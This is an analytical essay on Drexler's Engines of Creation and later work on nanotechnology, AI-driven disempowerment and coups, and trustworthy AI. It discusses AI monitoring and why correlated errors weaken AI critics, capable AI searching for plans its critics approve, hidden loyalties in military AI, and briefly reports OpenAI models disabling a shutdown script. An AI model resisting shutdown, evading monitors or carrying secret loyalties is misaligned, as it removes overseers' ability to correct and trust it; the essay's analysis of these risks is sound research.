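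- Evolution works by small changes, and each change usually has to be useful by itself. A manipulator arm that is useless until complete is unlikely to evolve, but an engineer could design it in one go.
- Weak forces hold a folded protein in shape. The bonds between carbon atoms in diamond are at least ten times stronger, and perhaps hundreds of times.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap with a design for an artificial red blood cell that Freitas published in 1998. The cell would be a hollow sphere of diamond or sapphire, a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that stores oxygen at a thousand times atmospheric pressure. By Freitas's calculation, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this design might well fail, but argue that an engineer needs only one that works.

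They take a doubling time of one hour for replicators from Drexler's *Nanosystems*. This is more cautious than the thousand seconds in *Engines of Creation*, but 24 doublings a day would still turn one replicator into nearly 17 million. They also cite Freitas's calculation that airborne replicators could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in less than three days. Each machine might carry a tiny amount of botulinum toxin, a millionth of a gram of which can kill a person.

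### The chemistry and the replies

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist examined how close anyone had come to building diamond-like machines. The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They wanted to build with diamond by pressing carbon atoms into place and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

In their basic operation, a tiny tool holding a pair of carbon atoms would press them onto a diamond surface and pull away, leaving them behind. But the bonds that let the tool carry the atoms also make it hard to release them. In an early simulation, the best version of the tool failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five. In a later simulation it succeeded every time, which the physicist found hard to believe. The early study also found that two tools could stick together if they met,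 so a factory would have to keep its tools apart.

Laboratory work stopped at an earlier stage. Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist, spent ten months trying to get clear images of a diamond surface with an atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a very fine tip. He got only a few poor ones. Without good images, nobody could have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. His team moved to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch made of atoms. But when he told his fellow physicist that Yudkowsky's scenario was "a long, long, loooong way" off, nobody had built even a simple three-dimensional structure atom by atom with such a microscope.

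The failure of one small project is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. The physicist's more relevant objection is that better thinking would not remove the need for experiments. The equations that govern atoms are too hard to solve exactly for large structures, so researchers use approximations and check them in a laboratory. An AI that relied on human staff would have to work at their pace. It could use an automated laboratory instead, but people would have to build it, which would probably take years. The physicist also thought people would have a good chance of noticing the work.

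Yudkowsky and Soares reply that solving the problem mostly takes thinking and that the testing need not take long, but they call this their "best guess". If they are wrong and the experiments are slow, Amdahl's formula implies that most of the gain from fast thought would be lost.

A reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* argued that the right comparison was with a million cooperating superintelligences, which might work openly with human helpers. The reader guessed about a 50% chance of something like a very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5% that it would use diamond-like materials. The physicist gave diamond-like nanofactories at most a 10% chance of being possible, but was more than 95% confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria could exist. So they mainly disagree about how long such a machine would take to develop and whether so many superintelligences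 would cooperate.

Yudkowsky responded in the comments by largely replacing the word "diamondoid" with "covalently bonded" when describing the bacteria, because the older term drew attention to the lack of any known way to build with diamond. The physicist objected that the new phrase was worse, since covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, also hold together the molecules of every living bacterium. Yudkowsky presumably meant that strong bonds would replace the weaker forces that keep proteins folded, but the physicist pointed out that weak forces are often useful in a machine that has to pick things up and release them.

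Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries would rather leave nanotechnology out of the argument. *For FAI*, a post on LessWrong, says that casual references to it set off "every crackpot alarm I have". Yudkowsky and Soares mostly left it out of their book, and the book's takeover scenario doesn't use atomically precise manufacturing. In the supplement, they say that nanotechnology isn't critical to their argument because a superintelligence would win without it.

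If the chemists' objections are right, they affect how, and how quickly, an AI might displace people more than whether it could. Without nanotechnology, an AI would depend for longer on existing factories and power stations and the people who run them. Those people would have more time to notice what it was doing and stop it.

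## States that no longer need their people

The second danger in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* is that governments might stop depending on the people who run factories and power stations. In this scenario the machines obey the states that own them, and the threat comes from those states.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler compares a state to a dog, which is more than a clump of cells because its structure affects how they behave. He regards both as evolved systems. Dogs evolved largely to please people, since people decided which dogs to keep and breed, but states evolved under other pressures and survived by using people as leaders, police and soldiers. Presidents complain that they have little power, officials follow rules, and voters curse the result. "The state acts and people affect it," he writes, "yet no one can claim to control it." Even a king had to act within certain limits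 to remain king.

The rest of the argument has roughly these steps:

1. States keep the practices that help them survive, whether or not anyone wants them.
2. Survival has required human labour, so even a harsh state had a reason to keep its people alive and working.
3. Assemblers could do the manual work, and AI systems could replace engineers, scientists, administrators and even leaders.
4. A state with both could prosper while "discarding anyone, or even (in principle) everyone".

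The fourth step describes what a state could do, but Drexler thinks what it would do depends on whether the state exists to serve the people or the people exist to serve the state. He thinks democracies roughly serve their people. A democracy that no longer needed taxpayers or soldiers would have new options, some of which might be welcome. A state that had evolved to exploit people would lose its main reason to keep them. Totalitarian governments had already killed millions of their own citizens when this was expensive and hard to organise, and advanced technology would make it easy. He concludes that "we cannot afford to have an oppressive state take the lead".

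### Listening to everyone

A state that still had a use for its people could control them much more tightly. Drexler expected assemblers to fill people's surroundings with tiny surveillance devices, and AI systems that understood speech to listen in. A government could then hear everyone "without employing half the population as listeners". Half is barely an exaggeration, because if each listener can follow one person for an eight-hour shift, half the population would have to spend its working day listening to the other half. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of some 16 million, but heard only a fraction of what people said.

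The mass eavesdropping Drexler forecast no longer requires assemblers. Most adults carry a phone with a microphone, software can transcribe speech, and a language model can search the transcripts for dissent. Law and encryption now limit such eavesdropping more than a shortage of listeners does. Drexler also imagined governments using molecular machines to "tranquilize, lobotomize, or otherwise modify entire populations", which remains far out of reach. He found some consolation in thinking that a state able to enslave people biologically would probably kill them instead.

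Replacing the listeners and guards would also remove people who might disobey. On 9 October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let some 70,000 demonstrators march past, and the East German government fell within weeks. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a government that relies on human security forces can't do too much harm to the population it recruits them from, and those forces can refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints.

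### Did the need for labour restrain states?

Drexler's second step resembles a familiar view in the social sciences. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant them political rights. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later.

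But people can need workers and still treat them badly, as slaveholders did. After the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, serfdom gradually disappeared in England, while landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually bound their peasants more tightly. In several Gulf states today, migrants do most of the work and have few rights, while citizens whose labour matters much less receive generous benefits. People seem to have gained protection when they could withhold their work, leave, vote or rebel, and being useful helped only when it gave them one of these powers.

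Drexler's premise is more plausible as a claim about killing than about decent treatment, because a slaveholder can mistreat a slave but loses money if the slave dies. Even then it is only a tendency, since the Khmer Rouge depended on farm labour but still killed or starved a large part of Cambodia's population.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) considers other reasons why states came to care more about people over the past few centuries. One is moral and political change since the Enlightenment. Another is wealth, because poor societies could not have afforded modern medicine or welfare. Drago and Laine expect AI to increase wealth and have mixed effects on values, but they think it would remove a third cause, the advantage states gained from having free, educated and prosperous citizens.

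Drago and Laine's evidence that incentives matter goes back to the Bronze Age. According to a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues that they summarise, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have weapons made of it, and this elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. A robot army would be more like bronze than iron, because a few people could field it without the consent of the rest.

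### Evidence from oil states

Oil states offer a partial test of Drexler's argument, because a government with enough oil revenue can fund itself without much help from its citizens. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. Many of these countries have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine named their "intelligence curse" after it.

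The pattern has large exceptions. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, spent decades under a single autocrat, and later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

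Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman inherited a serious rebellion when he took power in 1970, and he provided public services partly to secure peace. The rulers of Equatorial Guinea faced less threat of revolt.

Suppose spending *c* on a citizen raises a ruler's future revenue by *t* and reduces the ruler's expected losses from revolt or electoral defeat by *s*. A purely selfish ruler spends the money if *t* + *s* is greater than *c*. Oil makes *t* small in both countries, but *s* was large in Oman and small in Equatorial Guinea. Drexler's argument about labour concerns only *t*. His passage on surveillance matters just as much, because a government that can hear every plot and doesn't depend on human soldiers has little reason to fear a revolt, which reduces *s*.

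Drago and Laine similarly doubt that fear of revolt would protect anyone for long under an autocrat with advanced AI, since the government could spot conspiracies early and use drones against an uprising. They also expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army. AI would keep improving and could take over those jobs too.

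The example of the Democratic Republic of Congo weakens their case. They cite its $24 trillion of untapped minerals and widespread poverty, but minerals still in the ground don't pay for a government, and decades of war would have impoverished the country anyway.

### Would democracies hold?

Norway is the most encouraging case. It had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This supports Drexler's distinction between states that serve people and states that use them.

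No democracy has fully tested Drexler's scenario, because every one has needed its people. Even in Norway, oil supplies only about 30% of the government's revenue, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work, pay most of its taxes and staff its army.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how such a democracy might decay without anyone abolishing elections. Politicians could come to rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and even explain what existing law means. The laws might become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI help. Oversight boards would continue to meet, but they would need more AI to check the AI. People would still vote, but their votes would have less and less effect on what the government did.

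Redistribution might make this worse. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the companies that owned it and pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate problem, but governments have had to listen to taxpayers partly because they needed the money. If citizens instead relied on the government for their income, it would have economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because people would no longer depend on the labour market but would depend entirely on the state.

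Competition between states could add to the pressure, because selection acts on democracies as well as dictatorships. Drexler doesn't pursue this point when he discusses democracies, but Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone could fall behind countries that spent the money on more AI.

How far a state would fall behind by supporting its people depends on the cost. If AI made an economy ten times larger, a government could give everyone today's average income with a tenth of the new output. Rich democracies already spend about a fifth of their output on social programmes, and less generous states haven't outcompeted them. Part of that spending pays for itself by keeping workers healthy, a benefit that would disappear once the economy no longer needed workers. Even so, a tenth of output is a modest handicap except in a very close race. Competition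 is therefore a better reason to expect people to lose influence than to expect a rich democracy to let them starve.

### Three arguments from 2025

Kulveit and colleagues give the broadest of three recent versions of the argument. They think governments, markets and culture serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If machines did the work, people would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. Culture might also change once AI systems could create and spread ideas without human help. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died with them, but machines could keep spreading one after its followers were gone.

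This could happen without a tyrant, even if each company, ministry or consumer had a good reason to hand over one more task and each AI system did exactly what its user asked. Early signs might also mislead people. In one economic model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce in simplified form, wages rise while automation is partial and collapse shortly before it is complete.

Drago and Laine focus on incentives and offer a rough measure of the danger: the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI companies came to supply something like the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, the curse would be taking hold. Unlike Drexler, they describe how companies might replace their workers, starting with a freeze on junior hiring and moving up through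 management as the systems improve. They propose delaying this by building tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and they would prohibit AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), consider a faster route. A coup has always needed many helpers, and any of them might refuse or talk. The paper describes three ways in which AI could let a handful of people, or even one, do without them:

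- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that person instead of to the law.
- The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their safety tests and later take part in a coup.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them for hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design.

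Drexler wrote about what a state could do to its people, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how a few individuals could capture the state. Their remedies include auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several independent suppliers.

| Argument | Who gains control | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | An oppressive state | It leads in assemblers and AI, and no longer needs workers |
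| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly no human being | Institutions hand over tasks one at a time |
| Drago and Laine | Governments and companies that control AI | They stop earning money from people |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | One person or a small group | Loyal machines replace the helpers a coup once needed |

None of the recent arguments requires assemblers, but like Drexler's, they rely on AI improving until it can do nearly all human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If failing governments and markets could no longer supply the chips, electricity and money that AI needs, progress might stall while states still depended on people.

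The three works parallel Drexler's argument. Kulveit and colleagues cite many sources but not Drexler, and they credit Tilly and the literature on rentier states for their account of why governments need citizens. Drago and Laine mention Drexler once, in a note about AI systems that work as tools instead of independent agents, which they link to his 2019 report. There is no evidence that the argument about coups came from him either. All three works could have drawn the idea from political science, which connected taxation with representation long before *Engines of Creation*.

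The possibility of a coup also weakens Drexler's conclusion. Keeping oppressive states from taking the lead would not be enough if the lead let a few people in a democracy seize power. His later proposal for a democratic leading force has the same problem. For this reason, Drago and Laine oppose putting advanced AI under a single national or global authority. They would rather spread it widely while building defences against pandemics, hacking and other misuse. That would reduce the risk of tyranny but leave more people able to cause a catastrophe if the defences failed.

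## Making AI systems that can be trusted

A government or company that takes the lead in AI still has to decide how far to rely on its own machines. In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler treats this mainly as a problem of reliability, and engineers have long known ways to get dependable results from undependable parts. He proposes four methods:

- Give a system more parts than it needs, so that it keeps working when some of them fail.
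- Have separate teams design parts for the same job and let the parts vote, since identical copies would share any mistake in the design.
- Build critics into an AI system to examine its plans and object to bad ones, as a conscience does.
- Have AI systems check one another.

The Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, combined extra parts with separate designs. Four of its computers ran the same program, which protected the crew if one machine broke. A fifth carried a backup program written by a different company, in case the main program was faulty.

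In an endnote, Drexler adds that only some AI systems need to be trustworthy. This makes the task much easier, as long as people can identify the trustworthy systems and those systems are strong enough to keep the others in check.

Drexler models trustworthy AI systems on human organisations. In chapter 12 he writes that "erratic people of limited competence can join to form stable, competent institutions". As examples, he says that no one died in space on the Moon missions and that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident.

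### The bridge held up by cables

Drexler illustrates redundancy with a suspension bridge that needs five cables to stay up. Each cable has a 1 in 365 chance of breaking on any given day, and workers replace broken cables before the next day. A bridge with exactly five cables would fall as soon as one broke, after 73 days on average.

With a sixth cable, the bridge falls only if at least two break on the same day. There are 15 possible pairs, so the daily chance is roughly 15 × (1/365)², or about 1 in 9,000. That gives an average life of about 24 years. With ten cables, at least six have to break on the same day. There are 210 possible sets of six, the daily chance is roughly 210 × (1/365)⁶, and the average life is about 31 billion years.

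The book says the bridge would last ten years with six cables and ten million years with ten, but the web edition flags an error in the example. The mistake may have come from counting every order in which the cables could break as a separate case, which gives about 12 years and 43 million years. With the correct figures, four extra cables extend the bridge's life from a generation to longer than the Sun's, which supports Drexler's point more strongly than his own figures did.

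But the calculation multiplies the chances together, which is valid only if the cables fail independently. Suppose a storm breaks all the cables together once a century on average. The ten-cable bridge would then last about 100 years instead of 31 billion, and a hundred more cables wouldn't help.

Shared causes of failure are common in real machines. One aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration damaged all three parts of a system that its designers had tripled for safety. Drexler proposes diverse designs to address this, but they help only if separate designers make different mistakes.

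### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

The best-known test of that assumption appeared the same year as Drexler's book. Engineers were already relying on voting programs or planning to. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and disconnected if they disagreed. A Swedish railway turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program for a missile-defence system. The program read simulated radar echoes, worked out 241 yes-or-no results and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it had passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran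 all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the answers with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were excellent. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures had been independent. Three or more would have been expected to fail together less than once in a million tests. This happened 704 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

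According to the published counts, the average program failed on about 702 tests in a million. If three of the 27 programs, picked at random, had voted, at least two of them would have been wrong on about 37 tests in a million, so voting would have made the system about 19 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have gone wrong about once in a million tests, an improvement of more than 600 times.

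The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and so did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

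Knight and Leveson cautioned that other software might behave differently, since their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Some supporters of voting programs still attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers complained that their critics had described their work inaccurately.

A nineteenfold improvement is well worth having, and it supports Drexler's advice to use diverse designs. But nobody could have known the figure without a gold program to check the answers against. An engineer who assumed independence would have thought the system over 30 times safer than it was.

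### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models may be less independent than the students, because different companies train them on much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference.

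Averaging the forecasts of *n* equally good models reduces the variance of the error, a standard measure of its size, to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of its original value, where *r* is the correlation between the models' errors. With a correlation of 0.77, consulting three models instead of one removes only 15% of the variance, and no number of models could remove more than 23%. Averaging the forecasts of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would remove more than half.

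*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. On one public leaderboard, it compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. This gap somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some answer keys contain mistakes. But models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

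Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took more care to separate shared mistakes from shared accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their measure therefore asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two models actually reach:

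similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, the score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike.

This matters for Drexler's internal critics, because developers already use models to grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was clearly better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues found that such judges are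 too generous to weaker models because they mark wrong answers as right when they would give the same wrong answers themselves.

Both studies used models that are now old and mostly measured mistakes on exam questions. They didn't test whether one model would overlook another's harmful plan. Goel and colleagues also note that they showed a correlation, not a cause. Still, the trend is bad for Drexler's proposal, because adding another AI critic may help least when systems are too capable for people to check, which is when developers will depend most on AI critics.

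The obvious remedy is to use checkers of a different kind. A program that verifies mathematical proofs doesn't learn from the internet, so it is unlikely to share a language model's mistakes. Knight and Leveson made a similar suggestion, pointing out that hardware designers plan for diversity by looking for ways several parts could fail together and changing the design to prevent them. Goel and colleagues also found that when one model taught another, the student improved more if the two had started with different weaknesses.

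### What the voters are voting for

Drexler's proposal would have a gap even if the designs were fully independent. Knight and Leveson could count failures because they knew what the program was supposed to do. All 27 students worked from the same specification. If it had mistakenly called for launching interceptors at passenger jets, 27 programs that followed it correctly would all have voted to launch, and the vote would not have revealed the mistake.

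Much of the problem with advanced AI is specifying what it should do. Redundancy can help a machine do reliably what its designers asked for, but it doesn't help them decide what to ask for. If the literal reading of an instruction is disastrous, ten systems that all interpret it literally will agree on the same disastrous result. An internal critic needs a standard of good and bad before it can act as a conscience, and the proposal in chapter 11 doesn't supply one. The critic must also be protected from the rest of the system, which could otherwise corrupt it as EURISKO's parasites corrupted the ratings.

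Drexler's mutual checks are more convincing against blunders than against an AI with goals of its own that is trying to get past them. A faulty part, such as a cable, fails at random, but a capable AI might search for the one plan that all its critics would approve. That search could find a weakness that random tests would hit only once in a million tries.

### From the Agora to AI services

One way to avoid this danger would be never to build a single powerful agent. Drexler's early version of this idea was the Agora, a market in which simple programs would buy and sell services. He and the computer scientist Mark Miller worked out the details in *Markets and Computation* (1988). Each program would pay for the processor time and storage it used and charge other programs for its work. Other programs could access its data only by request. A program would earn enough to keep running only if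 it did useful work cheaply. The whole system could become highly capable even though no single program understood or controlled very much.

A market of this kind limits theft because a program can't rewrite another's accounts. But it rewards whatever customers will pay for, so a program that only seemed useful could prosper if its customers couldn't tell the difference. Like voting, the market needs someone who can judge the results.

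Drexler traces his later thinking to discussions of AI safety around 1990 with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) updated the idea by replacing the market of small programs with a wide range of AI services. According to *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, he argues that such services could be superintelligent without acting like a single opaque agent. AI tools would automate more and more of AI development, so the technology could improve itself without any one system rewriting itself. People could keep control of the main strategic decisions and use the services to study how to make agents safe.

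A review on Slate Star Codex illustrates the point with a superintelligent version of Google Translate. It might handle hundreds of languages and multilingual puns better than any person, but it would still be a translation app. The example is a good answer to the claim that great ability must come with ambition. It is less convincing for a service that runs a company or a research programme, because such work can take months and involves overcoming unforeseen obstacles.

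### Drexler's recent work and its critics

Drexler has developed the argument since 2024 in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he quotes Turing, Minsky and others who feared that machines would take control, then says that people don't have to trust systems smarter than themselves. He gives a reason in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025). Animals that failed to protect themselves left no descendants, so every intelligence people have known has a drive to survive. Developers instead select AI models for how well they perform tasks, which Drexler thinks need not produce such a drive.

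*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of the series that Drexler published by January 2026, describes how powerful AI might work without a single agent in charge. Suppose a country wants to rebuild its electricity grid. Several models propose plans and criticise one another's. People choose a plan, with other models advising them on the risks. Specialised systems carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

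This partly fills the gap left in 1986, because people decide what to aim for at each stage. In his endnote, Drexler required some AI systems to be trustworthy, but he now says trust can come from the structure of the whole system, "not from guarantees that every component be reliable". He expects AI systems acting as competitors, critics and monitors to find it hard to collude because they have opposing jobs and different training.

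The studies of correlated errors are a problem for this design too, because two models with opposing jobs can miss the same flaw without colluding. Drexler's case therefore depends on the varied training he calls for, and the 2025 studies suggest that using models from different companies isn't enough to achieve it. He also offers no experiment in which AI systems with opposing roles resisted a determined attempt to collude.

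Drexler accepts that an AI pursuing an unlimited goal would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. He denies that capable systems must have such goals, and says that a task with a deadline and a budget doesn't create them. OpenAI models disabled a shutdown script while working on a set of maths problems, which suggests that limiting the task doesn't always prevent such behaviour, although clearer instructions stopped them.

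Nate Soares takes the opposing position in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, which predates Drexler's article. He argues that an AI able to reach long-term goals has to keep finding new ways around obstacles, and that this persistence is all he means by wanting. One contributor to the discussion grants that language models seem to have no lasting preferences unless someone connects them to software meant to provide some. Drexler could agree, which would leave the dispute largely about whether developers will refrain from building such agents when customers want work done without supervision. Drexler's designs can't force developers to refrain.

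Other critics question Drexler's judgement. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* cites an evaluation that ranked Drexler last among seven futurists who made 30-year forecasts in 1995. He had predicted that by 2026 there would be assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds, and that a large part of the economy would be outside the solar system. The commenter also credits the 1986 book with foreseeing a global hypertext system. Drexler's record is a good reason to distrust his dates, but it is weaker evidence about whether giving AI systems opposing roles would work, which engineers could test.

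*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, the guide that prompted these comments, is sympathetic to Drexler and praises him for refusing to think of AI as a kind of person. A reader of the LessWrong version found Drexler's summary article vague and suspected that an AI had written much of it. Drexler had disclosed that Claude identified and summarised the main ideas, and that he guided the revisions and edited the result.

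### A court for technical facts

People choosing between plans proposed by AI systems need a way to settle whether those systems are reliable. In chapter 13, Drexler listed "Can we trust this AI system?" among the technical questions that society would soon have to answer. He thought existing methods for answering such questions were poor. Expert committees met in secret, rival groups recruited opposing Nobel laureates, and the press reported both sides without being able to judge between them. The public then judged each claim by who had made it.

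Drexler compares the way technical disputes are settled in public to medieval justice. Opponents fight in the press until one side is politically defeated, as in trial by battle. Experts vouch for a claim until enough of them have done so, much as neighbours once swore to an accused man's honesty. Courts replaced these methods with due process: specific charges, a chance for both sides to question each other, an impartial jury, a judge to enforce the rules and a public hearing. Scientific journals have some of the same features, but they work slowly and concentrate on questions that interest scientists.

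He therefore proposes a fact forum, which would combine the two. It draws on an earlier proposal by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, which became known as the science court. The procedure has roughly these steps:

1. Each side lists the facts it considers most important, in order.
2. The sides argue, cross-examine each other and negotiate, starting with the statements at the top of the lists.
3. A referee looks for wording that both sides can accept.
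4. A technical panel writes an opinion on whatever remains in dispute, explaining what people know and what is still uncertain.

The forum might establish facts, such as how often an AI system hides its mistakes, but voters and their representatives would decide policy, including how much risk to accept. This division is sensible, although facts and policy are not always easy to separate. Whether a system is "trustworthy" depends partly on what someone plans to use it for, so the two sides would first have to break the question into claims that evidence could settle.

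Drexler also notes that some AI researchers were building due-process principles into their programs. A modern counterpart is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question so that a judge can assess the answer. Goel and colleagues call debate one of the more promising forms of oversight, but their measure of similarity doesn't yet extend to it.

A fact forum could also establish why a claim is true. Suppose a company claims that its latest model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The panel might agree, but only because the model isn't yet capable enough to cause one. People would then know not to assume the same of the company's next model.

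Openness would be harder to achieve. Drexler wanted public proceedings "to prevent hidden rot", but evidence about an AI system can include details that would help an attacker or competitor. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of its rate of progress for this kind of reason. A forum could show its panel such details in private, but the public would then have to trust the panel.

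## The argument that research cannot be stopped

In chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argues that we could not gain time to find out whether to trust AI systems by stopping work on more powerful ones. He considers seven strategies for dealing with nanotechnology and AI. Four are attempts to stop research, and three are ways of conducting the race to develop these technologies. He thinks none would be enough by itself.

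### Four ways to stop

Drexler argues that if researchers refuse to do dangerous work, "others will carry the work forward". In his view, campaigners could get research banned in a city, a country or even an alliance, but only where people have some power over their government, so a ban would at most let a more repressive state take the lead.

Drexler grants that giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally makes some sense, because they can destroy a country but can't occupy or govern it. But he argues that an aggressive state with assemblers and AI could rule or exterminate "even a nation of Gandhis". He also thinks campaigns for local bans would use up activists' energy and alienate researchers who share their worries.

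A verified worldwide ban seemed more promising to him, and he thought one might work for nuclear weapons. He gives two reasons why it would fail for AI:

- No line marks where to stop. Nuclear weapons require particular isotopes of rare metals, so a treaty can define them. Ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, and each step brings medical, military or economic benefits.
- Inspectors could not find the work. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, which limits what a country can hide. AI software is intangible, so nobody could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" wasn't close to a breakthrough.

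The last option is to suppress research by force. One power would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals, watch the whole world forever and resist developing the technology itself. Drexler calls this "hardly a safe policy". His own plan is partly similar, however, because in chapter 11 he expects whoever develops assemblers first to use the resulting strength, if necessary, to stop opponents from catching up.

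### Three ways to race

If stopping is futile, the democracies could try to win outright. Drexler doubted they could do so secretly, because the work would involve too many people for too many years. Soviet analysts would learn of it and fear a decisive weapon, and their leaders might attack while they still could.

A balance of power had helped keep the peace for four decades, but it depended on slow change. A country could be several years behind its rival in technology and still roughly match it militarily. With fast replicators or advanced AI, Drexler writes, "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

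This claim depends on Drexler's millionfold speedup, at which a day is worth about 2,700 years of thought and a rival one day behind would be hopelessly outclassed. If AI makes researchers only ten times as productive, which is Cotra's guess for Anthropic in 2026, a day's lag amounts to ten days of work at the old pace, a disadvantage but hardly a fatal one. The claim therefore applies to a late stage of the race, after machines have taken over most of the research.

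The remaining option was to develop the technologies jointly with the Soviet Union, which Drexler thought was more practical than it sounded. In arms control, each side tries to hinder the other, and negotiators argue over the meaning of words. Engineers on a joint project share a goal and a language of mathematics and diagrams, and the two countries had flown a space mission together in the 1970s. He also pointed out that verifying a ban would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, a relationship as close as full cooperation.

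But equal strength would not make anyone safe, because whoever attacked first would win, as in a standoff between two gunmen. Joint development would also not protect against other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

### Selective delay and a comfortable lead

Drexler still saw a role for opposition to research. He wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold back particular dangers until people were prepared for them. Activists would help guide research instead of trying to halt it. Meanwhile, the democracies would keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because people who think they are losing a race tend to panic. The democracies would use the time to build active shields, the automated defences he proposed.

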